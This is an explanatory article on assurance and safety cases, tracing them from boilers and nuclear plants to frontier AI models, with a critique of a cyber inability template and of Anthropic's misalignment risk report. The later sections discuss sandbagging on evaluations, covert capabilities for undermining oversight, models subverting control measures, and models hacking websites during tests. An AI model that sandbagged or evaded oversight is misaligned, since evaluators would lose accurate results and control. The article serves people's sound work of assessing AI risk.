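# Assurance cases for AI systems: recording and reviewing claims about what a model can do

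## What is an assurance case?

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. Engineers have long written such documents to justify running nuclear reactors, oil platforms and railways. In those industries they are usually called safety cases, meaning assurance cases whose top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. The companies that build the most capable AI models have recently begun to write assurance cases, or similar documents, to argue that a model lacks some dangerous ability or is safe enough to release.

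### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim states a property of the system, the evidence is what the case's author has found out about the system, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. According to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, any rational way of certifying a machine rests on these elements at least tacitly; an assurance case adds the requirement that its author write all of them down, including the argument.

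A landlord who wants to satisfy a tenant about an old gas boiler could make a simple assurance case. The claim is that the boiler is safe to use until next October. The evidence is a gas engineer's inspection record and a log of tests on the carbon monoxide alarm. The argument is that a boiler like this hurts people by leaking gas or giving off carbon monoxide, that the engineer found no leak and a clear flue, and that the alarm will wake the tenant if the flue blocks later. If the tenant has a small child and asks about scalding water, the landlord's documents are all still accurate, but the argument doesn't cover that danger. Specialists call this kind of objection a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

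The formal definition comes from *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary volume of standard 15026, which ISO, IEC and IEEE publish jointly. It defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that provides a "convincing and sound argument for a claim" on the basis of tangible evidence in a given context. "Sound" has its logical meaning here: the argument must be valid, so that true premises would guarantee the conclusion, and every premise must be true. An earlier version, cited in Adler and Klaes's *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), required only that the artefact support the contention that its top claim held. Read literally, the new definition means that a document with one false premise is not an assurance case, however good its author's reasons for believing it. The definition is best read as an aim, since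 nobody can be certain of meeting it on the day of signing. Rushby describes the arguments in real cases as inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion without proving it.

The standard also requires a claim to be a statement, either true or false, about limits on an unambiguously defined property. The claim should cover how long the limits hold, under what conditions and with how much uncertainty. "The boiler is safe" does not meet these requirements. "With the windows shut, carbon monoxide in the flat stays below 10 parts per million until October" lacks only a statement of uncertainty.

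For anything much bigger than a boiler, the author breaks the top claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until each one rests on evidence. An argument step is the stated reason why the items below support the claim above. Rushby gives every step the same logical form:

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ imply c

Here c is the claim and each p is a subclaim or a piece of evidence. The premises are never joined by "or", because the author commits to establishing all of them. If any premise fails, c lacks adequate support.

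### What it is not

A test report records results. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, test results are one kind of evidence, alongside inspections, simulations and audits, and the argument explains why they are relevant to the claim. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, also treats assurance as more than a collection of tests or documents. Suppose a model solves 3 of 40 hacking exercises. A test report would record that score. An assurance case would also have to explain why the 37 failures support the claim that the model could not help someone break into a bank. It could argue, for instance, that the exercises resemble the real task and that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

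A system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model, gathers many such results and describes the model's safeguards. It may contain all the evidence that a case would need, and some of the argument. But the format does not require the developer to state a top claim and connect each result to it, so readers may have to make those connections themselves. Industrial safety cases have had the same problem. In a 1995 passage that Rushby quotes, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid report that they always had to annotate and cross-reference such cases to extract the reasoning. They often found a convincing argument, "but the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader".

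A risk assessment comes before the assurance case. It lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each event would be, and sets out what to do about it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that in safety engineering this work underpins the case. Without it, a case can become a formality. The landlord's list of the ways boilers hurt people was a small risk assessment. The case uses that list as a premise, so it must also justify the list, which is why scalding water came up.

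ISO/IEC/IEEE also distinguish the assurance case from the assurance case report, a document that gives the claim and an index to the argument and evidence. By this definition, a company that publishes a summary of its reasoning has published a report, and the case behind it may be much longer.

### Two ways of drawing the argument

Authors can write a case as plain text, but many draw it, and two notations dominate. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a London firm. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) comes from the University of York. Its current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains. In GSN the boiler case would use these elements:

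| GSN element | Shape | In the boiler case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The boiler is safe to use until next October |
| Strategy (how subgoals support a goal) | Parallelogram | Argue over each way a boiler can hurt someone |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Engineer's inspection record; alarm test log |
| Context (the scope of the claim) | Rounded box | This boiler, in this flat, in ordinary household use |
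| Assumption (a statement left unsupported) | Oval marked A | Nobody alters the flue before October |

A sixth element, the justification, is an oval marked J that contains the author's reason for choosing a strategy or wording a goal in a certain way.

A CAE diagram of the same case would replace the goal with a claim, the strategy with an argument and the solution with evidence. Conditions such as the one about the flue would go into a "side-warrant" attached to the argument. The arrows would point the other way, from the evidence up to the claim. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis, with CAE users putting more work into the written justification of each step and GSN users relying on the diagram to show the overall reasoning.

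The SCSC standard includes a worked example from industry. The example's top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch addresses each hazard in turn. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, supports the subgoal that the first hazard has been eliminated. Fault-tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine, supports the subgoals that the second will occur less than once in a million years and the third less than once in a thousand years. An assumption in an oval reads "All hazards have been identified". The other branch concerns the software, which the builders developed to a stricter grade for the primary protection system than for the secondary one. SCSC suggests that a reader might reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that these grades suit the hazards, and prompting such questions is the diagram's main use.

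SCSC warns that drawing an argument does not make it true, and the drawings can also be misunderstood. GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its subgoals without a strategy between them. Rushby objects that each reader may then assume a different reason for the link. GSN's *Context* element has at least three competing interpretations. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) still describes the meaning of such notations as largely informal.

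### Arguing for safety instead of following rules

Early safety law named a hazard and prescribed a remedy. In 1862, a pumping engine's beam broke and blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery, suffocating 204 miners. Britain then required every coal seam to have at least two outlets. Prescription and inspection could work well. Rushby cites an 1899 assessment of the British boiler laws, which reported that explosions fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895, and deaths from 636 to 185, while working pressures rose. The approach is still used. The guidelines for airliner software, DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and as of 2015 Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements for it.

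Safety rules come from past accidents and familiar designs, and the people who wrote them seldom recorded their reasons. This makes it hard to tell whether following the rules will still make a new kind of machine safe. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator instead sets the goal, and the developer chooses the means and must argue that they achieve it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) attributes this approach to the view that the people who build and run a system are best placed to decide how to make it safe, especially in an industry that changes faster than its standards.

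Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which was led towards them by a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Legislation made them a requirement in 1965. The 1965 Act still governs the field, and under it the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) typically attaches 36 standard conditions to a site licence. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) describes most of these as "non-prescriptive and goal-setting". One condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and ONR notes that another calls for periodic review. The early cases were narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor type with a computer-based shutdown system, engineers found that they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They responded by requiring an explicit argument from the evidence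 to the goals.

In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended the goal-setting approach for workplace safety generally, arguing that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them. Offshore oil kept its older permit system until 1988, when an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases, and the industry adopted them. Railways did the same after their own disasters. Researchers at York developed GSN in the early 1990s because long prose arguments had proved hard to review. Safety cases later spread to medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires them for infusion pumps. They also spread to road vehicles. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 among the standards that promote them there.

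It is hard to tell how much safety cases have helped. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade of the change, but other measures the industry took after Piper Alpha may also have contributed. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries adopted it because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it worked. They also concede that it can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

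### How the method reached AI

Machine learning exposed the weakness of rules. Many industrial standards sort safety functions into integrity levels and list the measures that each level demands. Adler and Klaes explain why nobody can just add a list for neural networks. The standards never state how effective the software measures have to be, so there is no basis for choosing equally effective ones for a network. Where the standards do set numerical targets, networks miss them. A function at the strictest level may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, whereas in 2022 common image classifiers and similar models erred between once in ten and once in a thousand times. Adler and Klaes propose that the developer argue, case by case, that the chosen measures suffice. The argument can include the rest of the system, such as a second sensor or a lower speed, although it doesn't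 make the classifier more accurate.

The first assurance cases for AI concerned components with one job, such as a network that detects pedestrians or software that recommends treatment for sepsis. The top claim need not be about safety. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the method to a digital twin (a computer replica) of UK airspace, where the top claim is about how faithfully the twin matches the real airspace.

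Frontier models, the general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist, have no single job, and safety cases for them have a different origin. Feakins and colleagues trace them to 2024 papers by Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. Clymer et al. define a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular deployment setting. Buhl et al. require a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". Also in 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda. Its researchers later published sketches and templates, including an inability argument for cyberattacks, which holds that a model is safe in this respect because it cannot carry out the attack. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

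Habli and colleagues contrast a safety case for a car, which concerns a known system on known kinds of road, with frontier AI safety cases, which mostly concern whether a model's capabilities, apart from any particular use, threaten society. Feakins and colleagues go further and doubt that frontier AI developers have borrowed much from safety engineering beyond the name. Engineers build a safety case from the start of development and maintain it until they scrap the system, while frontier AI developers argue mainly at the moment of release, on the grounds that testing found no problems. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The comparison is not quite fair to AI developers, who train a model and then find out what it can do rather than designing its abilities one by one,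 and so have to rely more on testing. But they do choose the training data and the later training that shapes behaviour, and those choices are evidence that a safety case should include.

### The two readers

An assurance case has to serve both the people who build the system and the outsiders who must decide whether to believe them, such as regulators, auditors or customers. Builders get much of the value from writing the case. Habli and colleagues, following Cullen, say its first benefit is to assure developers and operators themselves that they have understood the risks and are managing them. Adler and Klaes observe that under a rule-based standard, an auditor can check every required document but can't check why those documents show that the system is safe, because that argument isn't written down.

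The two readers need different documents. A developer's own engineers can fill a gap from memory, often without noticing it, but an outsider cannot. The engineers can also share the author's blind spots, since people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. This tendency underlies Rushby's main reservation about custom-built cases. Apart from the developer, often only the regulator will read one, and that may be too few reviewers to catch what the developer missed. He recommends that authors start from outline arguments that many specialists have already examined closely.

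## How is a claim about a model's capabilities turned into a structured argument?

The easiest claims to argue for concern a component with one job. In 2021 Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for such components, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Suppose a carmaker wants a neural network to detect pedestrians, and the engineers responsible for the whole car have decided that it must stop for anyone on a crossing. AMLAS divides the argument that the network does its part into six stages:

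1. Scoping. The developer takes the safety requirement that the car's engineers have assigned to the detector, and records where and in what conditions the car will drive.
2. Requirements. The developer translates this into requirements that a network can be tested against. Some concern performance, such as the share of pedestrians it may miss, and others robustness, such as how it copes with rain or dusk. The argument must show that a network meeting them would also meet the original requirement.
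3. Data. The developer argues that the training and test images are relevant, complete, balanced and correctly labelled.
4. Learning. The developer justifies the type of network and the way of training it, using results on internal test data.
5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the training team test the network on images that the team has not seen.
6. Deployment. The developer argues that the network still meets its requirements inside the car, with the real cameras, and that the car can tolerate its remaining errors.

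For each stage, AMLAS supplies a GSN pattern, a diagram with blanks for the requirement, dataset or result. The stages depend on one another. An excellent verification score means little if the requirements left out people in wheelchairs, because the test images will probably leave them out too. The whole argument also depends on the requirement given at the scoping stage, which comes from the engineers of the larger system.

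### When there is no requirement to start from

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that developers train frontier models on huge amounts of uncurated data towards a low-level objective, such as predicting the next piece of text. This leaves no full list of intended behaviours to check, so a developer often names something dangerous and argues that the model can't do it.

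This means that a frontier model's failure at a dangerous task is evidence for the developer's safety claim, whereas a failure in a carmaker's detector is a problem to fix. If the testers write poor prompts or give the model the wrong tools, its score falls and the safety claim looks better supported. The argument therefore has to cover the quality of the testing as well as the result.

Clymer et al. (2024) sort the arguments a frontier developer can make into four types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the harmful thing, "even absent any safeguards" (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI*). In a control argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do it given the safeguards in place. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model might be able to do it but will consistently behave well.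 In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to believe.

With H for the harmful thing and T for a test, the core of an inability argument is short:

If the model could do H, it would pass T.
The model does not pass T.
Therefore the model cannot do H.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. The test record shows whether the model passed. The conditional premise is harder to defend because it depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the test, T, is no harder than H. If the model has to work alone in the test, but a real user would help it with the difficult parts, it can fail T and still contribute to H. The second is that the testers drew out as much of the model's ability as a determined user would.

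*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) sketches such an argument for a widely deployed model. Its top claim is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". Buhl et al. divide this claim into capability red lines, and the evidence has to show that the model doesn't cross any of them. Goemans and colleagues chose the same type of argument for their template because they considered it the simplest and best understood. They observed in 2024 that developers mostly relied on it, whether or not they said so. It is convenient because developers don't have to show that any filter or refusal works, but they can use it only while the model's relevant capabilities are weak.

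### A cyber case from top to bottom

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template in CAE, mainly using two kinds of argument step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and needs a premise that the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to test, and needs a premise that the two things are similar enough. The template includes these premises as side-claims. In the logical form that Rushby gives to every argument step, a side-claim is an additional premise.

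| The claim above | What replaces it | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable risk | It poses none from cyberattacks, none from weapons of mass destruction, none from loss of control, and so on | The list covers all major risks, and acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total |
| No unacceptable cyber risk | None from conventional attacks and none from novel ones | Every attack is one or the other |
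| None from conventional attacks | The model cannot give a certain kind of attacker significant help against a certain kind of target | The developer has chosen the right attackers, attacks and targets |
| The model cannot give that help | It stays below a threshold on two sets of exercises | The exercises and the threshold are a fair substitute for the real thing |
| It stays below the threshold | It does so in each of several test set-ups | The set-ups cover the ways an attacker might use the model |
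| It does so in a given set-up | The testers recorded a score below the threshold | The testing was sound and brought out the model's full ability |

Goemans and colleagues include the top row only to show where a cyber case would fit in a full safety case. They state the top claim without a number because, in their view, nobody could reliably evaluate a frontier model against a numerical risk threshold, and a number would make the claim look more rigorous than it was. They also leave out the model's benefits because, they say, whoever decides how much risk is acceptable will already have weighed them.

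Splitting attacks into conventional and novel makes the list complete by definition, since a novel attack is one that does not resemble the known ones. But all unforeseen attacks then go into the novel branch, and the developer cannot write tests for them.

On the conventional branch, each risk model combines an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. The template works through one in detail, in which a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit software weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI model cannot uplift this person, meaning raise their performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the risk models that demand the least sophisticated abilities, because an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less safe for language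 models than for people, who mostly learn easy things first, because a language model can fail at something simple and succeed at something that experts find difficult. A developer who relies on this ordering ought to defend it.

The developer can't test the model on a real power station, so the next step uses proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to retrieve a string hidden in a practice system. As an invented example, if non-experts with only a search engine solve 10 per cent of the exercises and apprentices solve 40 per cent, a cautious developer might set the threshold at 30 per cent. The figures would ideally come from experiments, but volunteers may not work as hard as a criminal would, so Goemans and colleagues also allow expert estimates. They record two defeaters for this step. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model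 does badly on, and abilities may combine in ways that separate scores miss. Having outsiders validate the choice of tasks would help with both.

The remaining rows concern the tests. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the exercises with the model's help. In an automated test, the model works as an agent, alone or with some human guidance. A developer may need both, because a technically skilled attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model. Once the claim has become a statement about a score, its author has to rule out underelicitation, meaning that the model could have done better. The template divides underelicitation into insufficient effort by the testers and sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk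 Report* (2026) has a separate subclaim about it, and a developer filling in the template now would need a much fuller branch on sandbagging.

The template gives no support for two substantive side-claims: that the choice of tasks and the threshold are the only aspects of the proxy tasks that need checking, and that poor effort and sandbagging are the only important sources of underelicitation. Both assume that nothing important has been left out. Goemans and colleagues call this difficulty "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. They also point out that their claims are either true or false, whereas a developer would hold each with some degree of confidence.

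The claim in the worked example would be hard to support for the strongest models of 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on Anthropic's document, mentions three incidents in which a model hacked real websites during an evaluation. A developer of such a model can still use the template for risk models with a higher threshold, or switch to one of the other argument types.

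### The branch without an argument

Feakins and colleagues object that the template links evidence directly to the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between.

They are right about the structure. The template lists three pieces of evidence under the claim: that the developer watches for new kinds of attack, that it will revise the safety case if it finds one, and that it has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. It names no argument step that connects them to the claim. This would matter little if it were only a point of notation, since other claims in the template also rest directly on evidence, including the side-claim that the developer has chosen its risk models well. The step from evidence to claim can also be trivial. If the claim is that the model solved 12 per cent of the exercises, a reliable record of that result is enough.

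In the novel-attack branch, the step from evidence to claim is far from trivial, because the claim is about the model but all three pieces of evidence are about the developer. The missing argument would have to be roughly that the developer will learn of a novel attack before it causes serious harm, will then be willing to act, and will stop the harm by acting, so the remaining risk is acceptable.

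Once those premises are written down, it is easy to see which of them are challenged by the defeaters that Goemans and colleagues list for this branch. Harm might come faster than the developer can respond. Developers also have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. And if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, it cannot take back the copies. Goemans and colleagues discuss all of this in their text, but they left it out of the part of the case where a reviewer would look for it.

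Writing out the premises also turns this branch into a different kind of argument, one that relies on what the developer will do to contain harm rather than on what the model is unable to do. It is closer to what Clymer et al. call a control argument, so the case as a whole is an inability argument only for attacks that somebody has already thought of.

### Eight claims about misalignment

The template is a proposal and is not based on a real model. Anthropic's 186-page report from August 2026 is about models that the company had built and was using. The report covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims, mostly about Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that it calls Model 2.

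By misalignment Anthropic means a computation in the model that could influence its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable. The misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, occurring over a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, occurring in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. thezvi restates the core argument, in which the risk is the sum of three parts: known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent. Each part is a product:

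risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

The eight claims then put rough limits on these quantities or deal with risks outside the sum.

| Claim | In brief | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | No single quantity; other claims rely on it |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Harm, known part |
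| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probability, pervasive part |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Probability and harm, context-dependent part |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Unmitigated fraction, those two parts |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate it if the misalignment is pervasive | Unmitigated fraction, pervasive part |
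| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Harm by routes that Anthropic did not list |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Misalignment that someone caused on purpose |

The formula is true by definition, but as thezvi says, that doesn't make it useful, since nobody knows how to measure its terms. It does show what each claim is for. It also reveals a gap, since no numbered claim limits the harm that pervasive misalignment would do if it existed. Anthropic relies instead on the low probability of such misalignment and, to a lesser extent, on mitigation.

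Claim 1, the capability claim, is an inability argument that the models lack strong covert capabilities, which are roughly those that would let a model deliberately undermine its developer's oversight. Claims 2 to 4 are trustworthiness arguments, mostly about how the models are disposed to behave, and Claims 5 and 6 are control arguments. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. The numbering doesn't show this dependence on Claim 1, but a GSN diagram would, so a reviewer short of time would know to start there.

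The graded wording needs careful reading. Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", has four subclaims:

- 3.1: experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- 3.2: experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- 3.3: it is somewhat unlikely that the training these models received produced it.
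- 3.4: it is unlikely given the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

None of the four subclaims is as strong as the claim they support, but they are separate reasons for believing it, and separate reasons can add up. In a decomposition this would be a mistake, because a whole cannot be more certain than its weakest necessary part. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each line of evidence is three times as likely if the misalignment is absent as if it is present. Four independent lines would reduce the probability of misalignment to about 1 per cent. If all four were the same observation in different forms, the probability would fall only to 25 per cent. So "very unlikely" depends on how independent the lines are, and they are not fully independent if several of them assume Claim 1, that the models could not have hidden the problem.

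Claim 5 is decomposed into subclaims that divide the possible harms by whether they are reversible and whether they come from use inside or outside the company, with a separate subclaim for sandbagging. All the subclaims therefore have to hold. Subclaim 5.4, on external use, is only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm, which is weaker than the "likely" in Claim 5. Anthropic adds that such harm is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. The "likely" in Claim 5 is justified only if external use accounts for so little of the harm that the difference doesn't matter.

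Claim 7 serves the same purpose as the template's completeness side-claims, and thezvi rejects it. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or manageable. But thezvi argues that preparing for eight particular dangers teaches a developer little about how it would cope with one it failed to anticipate. The eight pathways would be good evidence about a ninth only if Anthropic had not prepared specially for them. This is the strongest objection to the tree, because Anthropic could not answer it with better evidence on the eight pathways.

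The final step is the least explicit. In thezvi's account, Anthropic concludes from its claims that the covered risk is very low, but raises the rating to "low" because its uncertainty has increased. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that senior people disagreed about whether to raise the level. The caution is sensible, but none of the eight claims includes a rule for how much uncertainty should move the rating by one grade. The adjustment may make no difference, since Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

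Anthropic's document has much of what an assurance case needs. It defines its terms, states its claims as full sentences, sets out the core argument and lists its limitations in a separate section. The limitations are defeaters, though the document doesn't call them that. One is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which is a reason to doubt Claim 1. Another is that the models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, which is a reason to doubt subclaim 3.1, because that subclaim is inferred from earlier models. A full assurance case would attach each defeater to its claim and record the answer to it.

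The claims are also less precise than ISO/IEC/IEEE require. "Strong" sets no limit that a test result could exceed, whereas the lowest-level claims in the cyber template state that a model did not score above the apprentice baseline on a named set of exercises. None of the eight claims defines an acceptable level of risk, so they support a rating, but a safety case would need a further claim that the rating is good enough. An outsider also needs to be able to trace each claim to the records that support it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could assess the reasoning but not the underlying data.

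### What templates add

Anthropic had to design its own tree, and readers have to learn it before they can criticise it. A template saves both some of this work. Lee and colleagues use "template" to mean a reusable blueprint for a whole case, and "pattern" to mean a smaller piece of reasoning that can go into many cases, such as an argument from several layers of defence. Goemans and colleagues drew on earlier templates that Bloomfield and others had published in 2021 for autonomous vehicles.

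Lee and colleagues add a common vocabulary. They observe that teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim", which makes safety claims from different organisations hard to compare. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven families. The claim types include statements about what a model can or cannot do, and the argument types include comparison, causal explanation and appeals to norms. The categories may overlap, so a single test result might be both empirical and comparative evidence.

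They also offer patterns for four problems that older industries met less often: the developer discovers the system's abilities by testing it, there is no correct answer to test against, the system keeps changing, and somebody has to use a threshold to accept or reject it. Their case study is a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders, where there may be no correct answer because experts may disagree about which bid is best. The developer can then argue only that the system does no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that the existing systems used for such comparisons were often never formally certified. The comparison can show that the new system adds no risk, but not that the old one was good enough.

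Rushby's case for starting from outline arguments also applies to these templates. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal by Clymer et al. to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because that would bring back the fixed rules that safety cases were meant to replace. A template needn't go that far, since it leaves the developer to justify every side-claim for the model in question. But the side-claims are also the easiest lines to copy. A developer can copy the sentence "the selected risk models are adequate" without having done any risk modelling, and the finished diagram will look the same as if they had.

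## In what sense is an assurance case rigorous?

People use "formal" for several different properties, and an assurance case can have one of them and lack the others. Advocates can therefore be right to call the assurance case a rigorous method, and sometimes a formal one, even though a developer can copy a case from a template without doing the work it describes.

### Why write the argument out?

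Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of the idea for AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. AI companies had been publishing nonbinding ethics principles, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company followed its own. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. Unlike "We take security seriously", the statement "Nobody outside the company has a copy of the model's weights" is such a claim, since a single leaked copy would refute it.

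*Safety cases for frontier AI* extended this from single claims to the whole decision to release a model, partly because the format is flexible enough to still work when models and their safeguards change. In *Safety Cases* (2025), Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued that such cases can demonstrate safety to decision-makers and support the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives another reason for sketching cases in public. Researchers disagree widely about questions such as whether highly capable models will try to subvert the measures that control them. Anyone who writes a safety case for such a model has to take a position, which others can then challenge.

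Feakins and colleagues point out that the 2024 papers justify safety cases by their use in older safety-critical industries. This support is weak because nobody has conclusive evidence of how much safety cases helped there. We can make a better argument by looking at what happens when someone writes down a vague assurance.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this for the branch of the cyber inability template that had evidence but no argument. They invented the details for illustration. One of their claims is that the developer will detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

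- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the case's top claim becoming false.

The durations of one, five and one add up to seven only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues therefore add the premise that there is no delay between activities. Readers could easily miss this assumption in ordinary prose, but when it is listed separately, anyone who has worked in a large company has reason to doubt it.

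Because the claim in the example says "seven days" rather than "promptly", a drill or a real incident could show that it is false. The record of a successful shutdown drill supports only the third subclaim, so it can't make the monitoring look better than it is.

### Three meanings of "formal"

In the weakest sense, an assurance case is rigorous if its author uses a fixed notation. CAE and GSN diagrams are formal in this sense. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes another such notation, the "Formal Safety Assertion", which is a machine-readable record with fields for the property, its description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. Zhao's example records a value of 0.85 for an image classifier's accuracy under a particular attack. A program can read such records and block a release when a value is too low. But the value still comes from an ordinary test,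 so it doesn't guarantee anything about attacks the testers didn't try.

"Formal" can also mean that the steps are logically valid, so that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. An argument in plain English can be valid in this sense, and drawing an argument as a perfect diagram does not make it valid.

In the strongest sense, rigor means a mathematical proof about the system itself, which engineers call formal verification. Brundage and colleagues say they do not mean this by "verifiable", because they are mostly concerned with claims that nobody could establish with certainty. Even for ordinary software, a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who points out that mathematics cannot settle whether the specification describes something useful.

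A typical case for a frontier model has at most the notation. The cyber template goes further because its side-claims make many of its steps valid, though not those in the branch on novel attacks. Anthropic's risk report numbers its claims but writes them in prose, and it supports some of them with separate reasons that make them likely without guaranteeing them. Neither document contains a proof about the model.

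Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) why proof is hard to get. Assurance of aircraft software and similar systems depends on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, because training produces inner workings that people cannot follow in detail. They call "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposals, which hope to obtain guarantees anyway by combining a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier, speculative. Better tools for finding proofs would help with only part of the problem, since somebody would still have to define mathematically what counts as harm and how the world would respond to the model's output.

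Valid steps are a more realistic aim, but they guarantee less than they may seem to:

A model that cannot solve these exercises alone cannot help a person solve them.
This model cannot solve them alone.
Therefore this model cannot help a person solve them.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the first premise is false. Suppose the model can do only the first half of each exercise and the person can do only the second. Each would fail alone, but together they would succeed. Checking the argument's logical form would not reveal this mistake, and finding it takes someone who has thought about how people use models.

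### Building a case in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield, who co-founded the firm behind CAE, and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a method that makes an argument valid by construction so that people can concentrate on whether its premises are true. They build every argument from five kinds of step, called blocks. The examples of decomposition, substitution and evidence incorporation below come from Barrett and colleagues' fragment, and the other two are invented to match it.

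| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a general claim precise | "The developer can withdraw the model quickly" becomes "within seven days" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Detection, revision of the case, removal of the model |
| Calculation | Works out one quantity from others | Limits of one, five and one days give a limit of seven |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something else | A claim about losses from past novel attacks replaces one about losses from AI-enabled attacks |
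| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to a record | A drill record supports the claim about removal |

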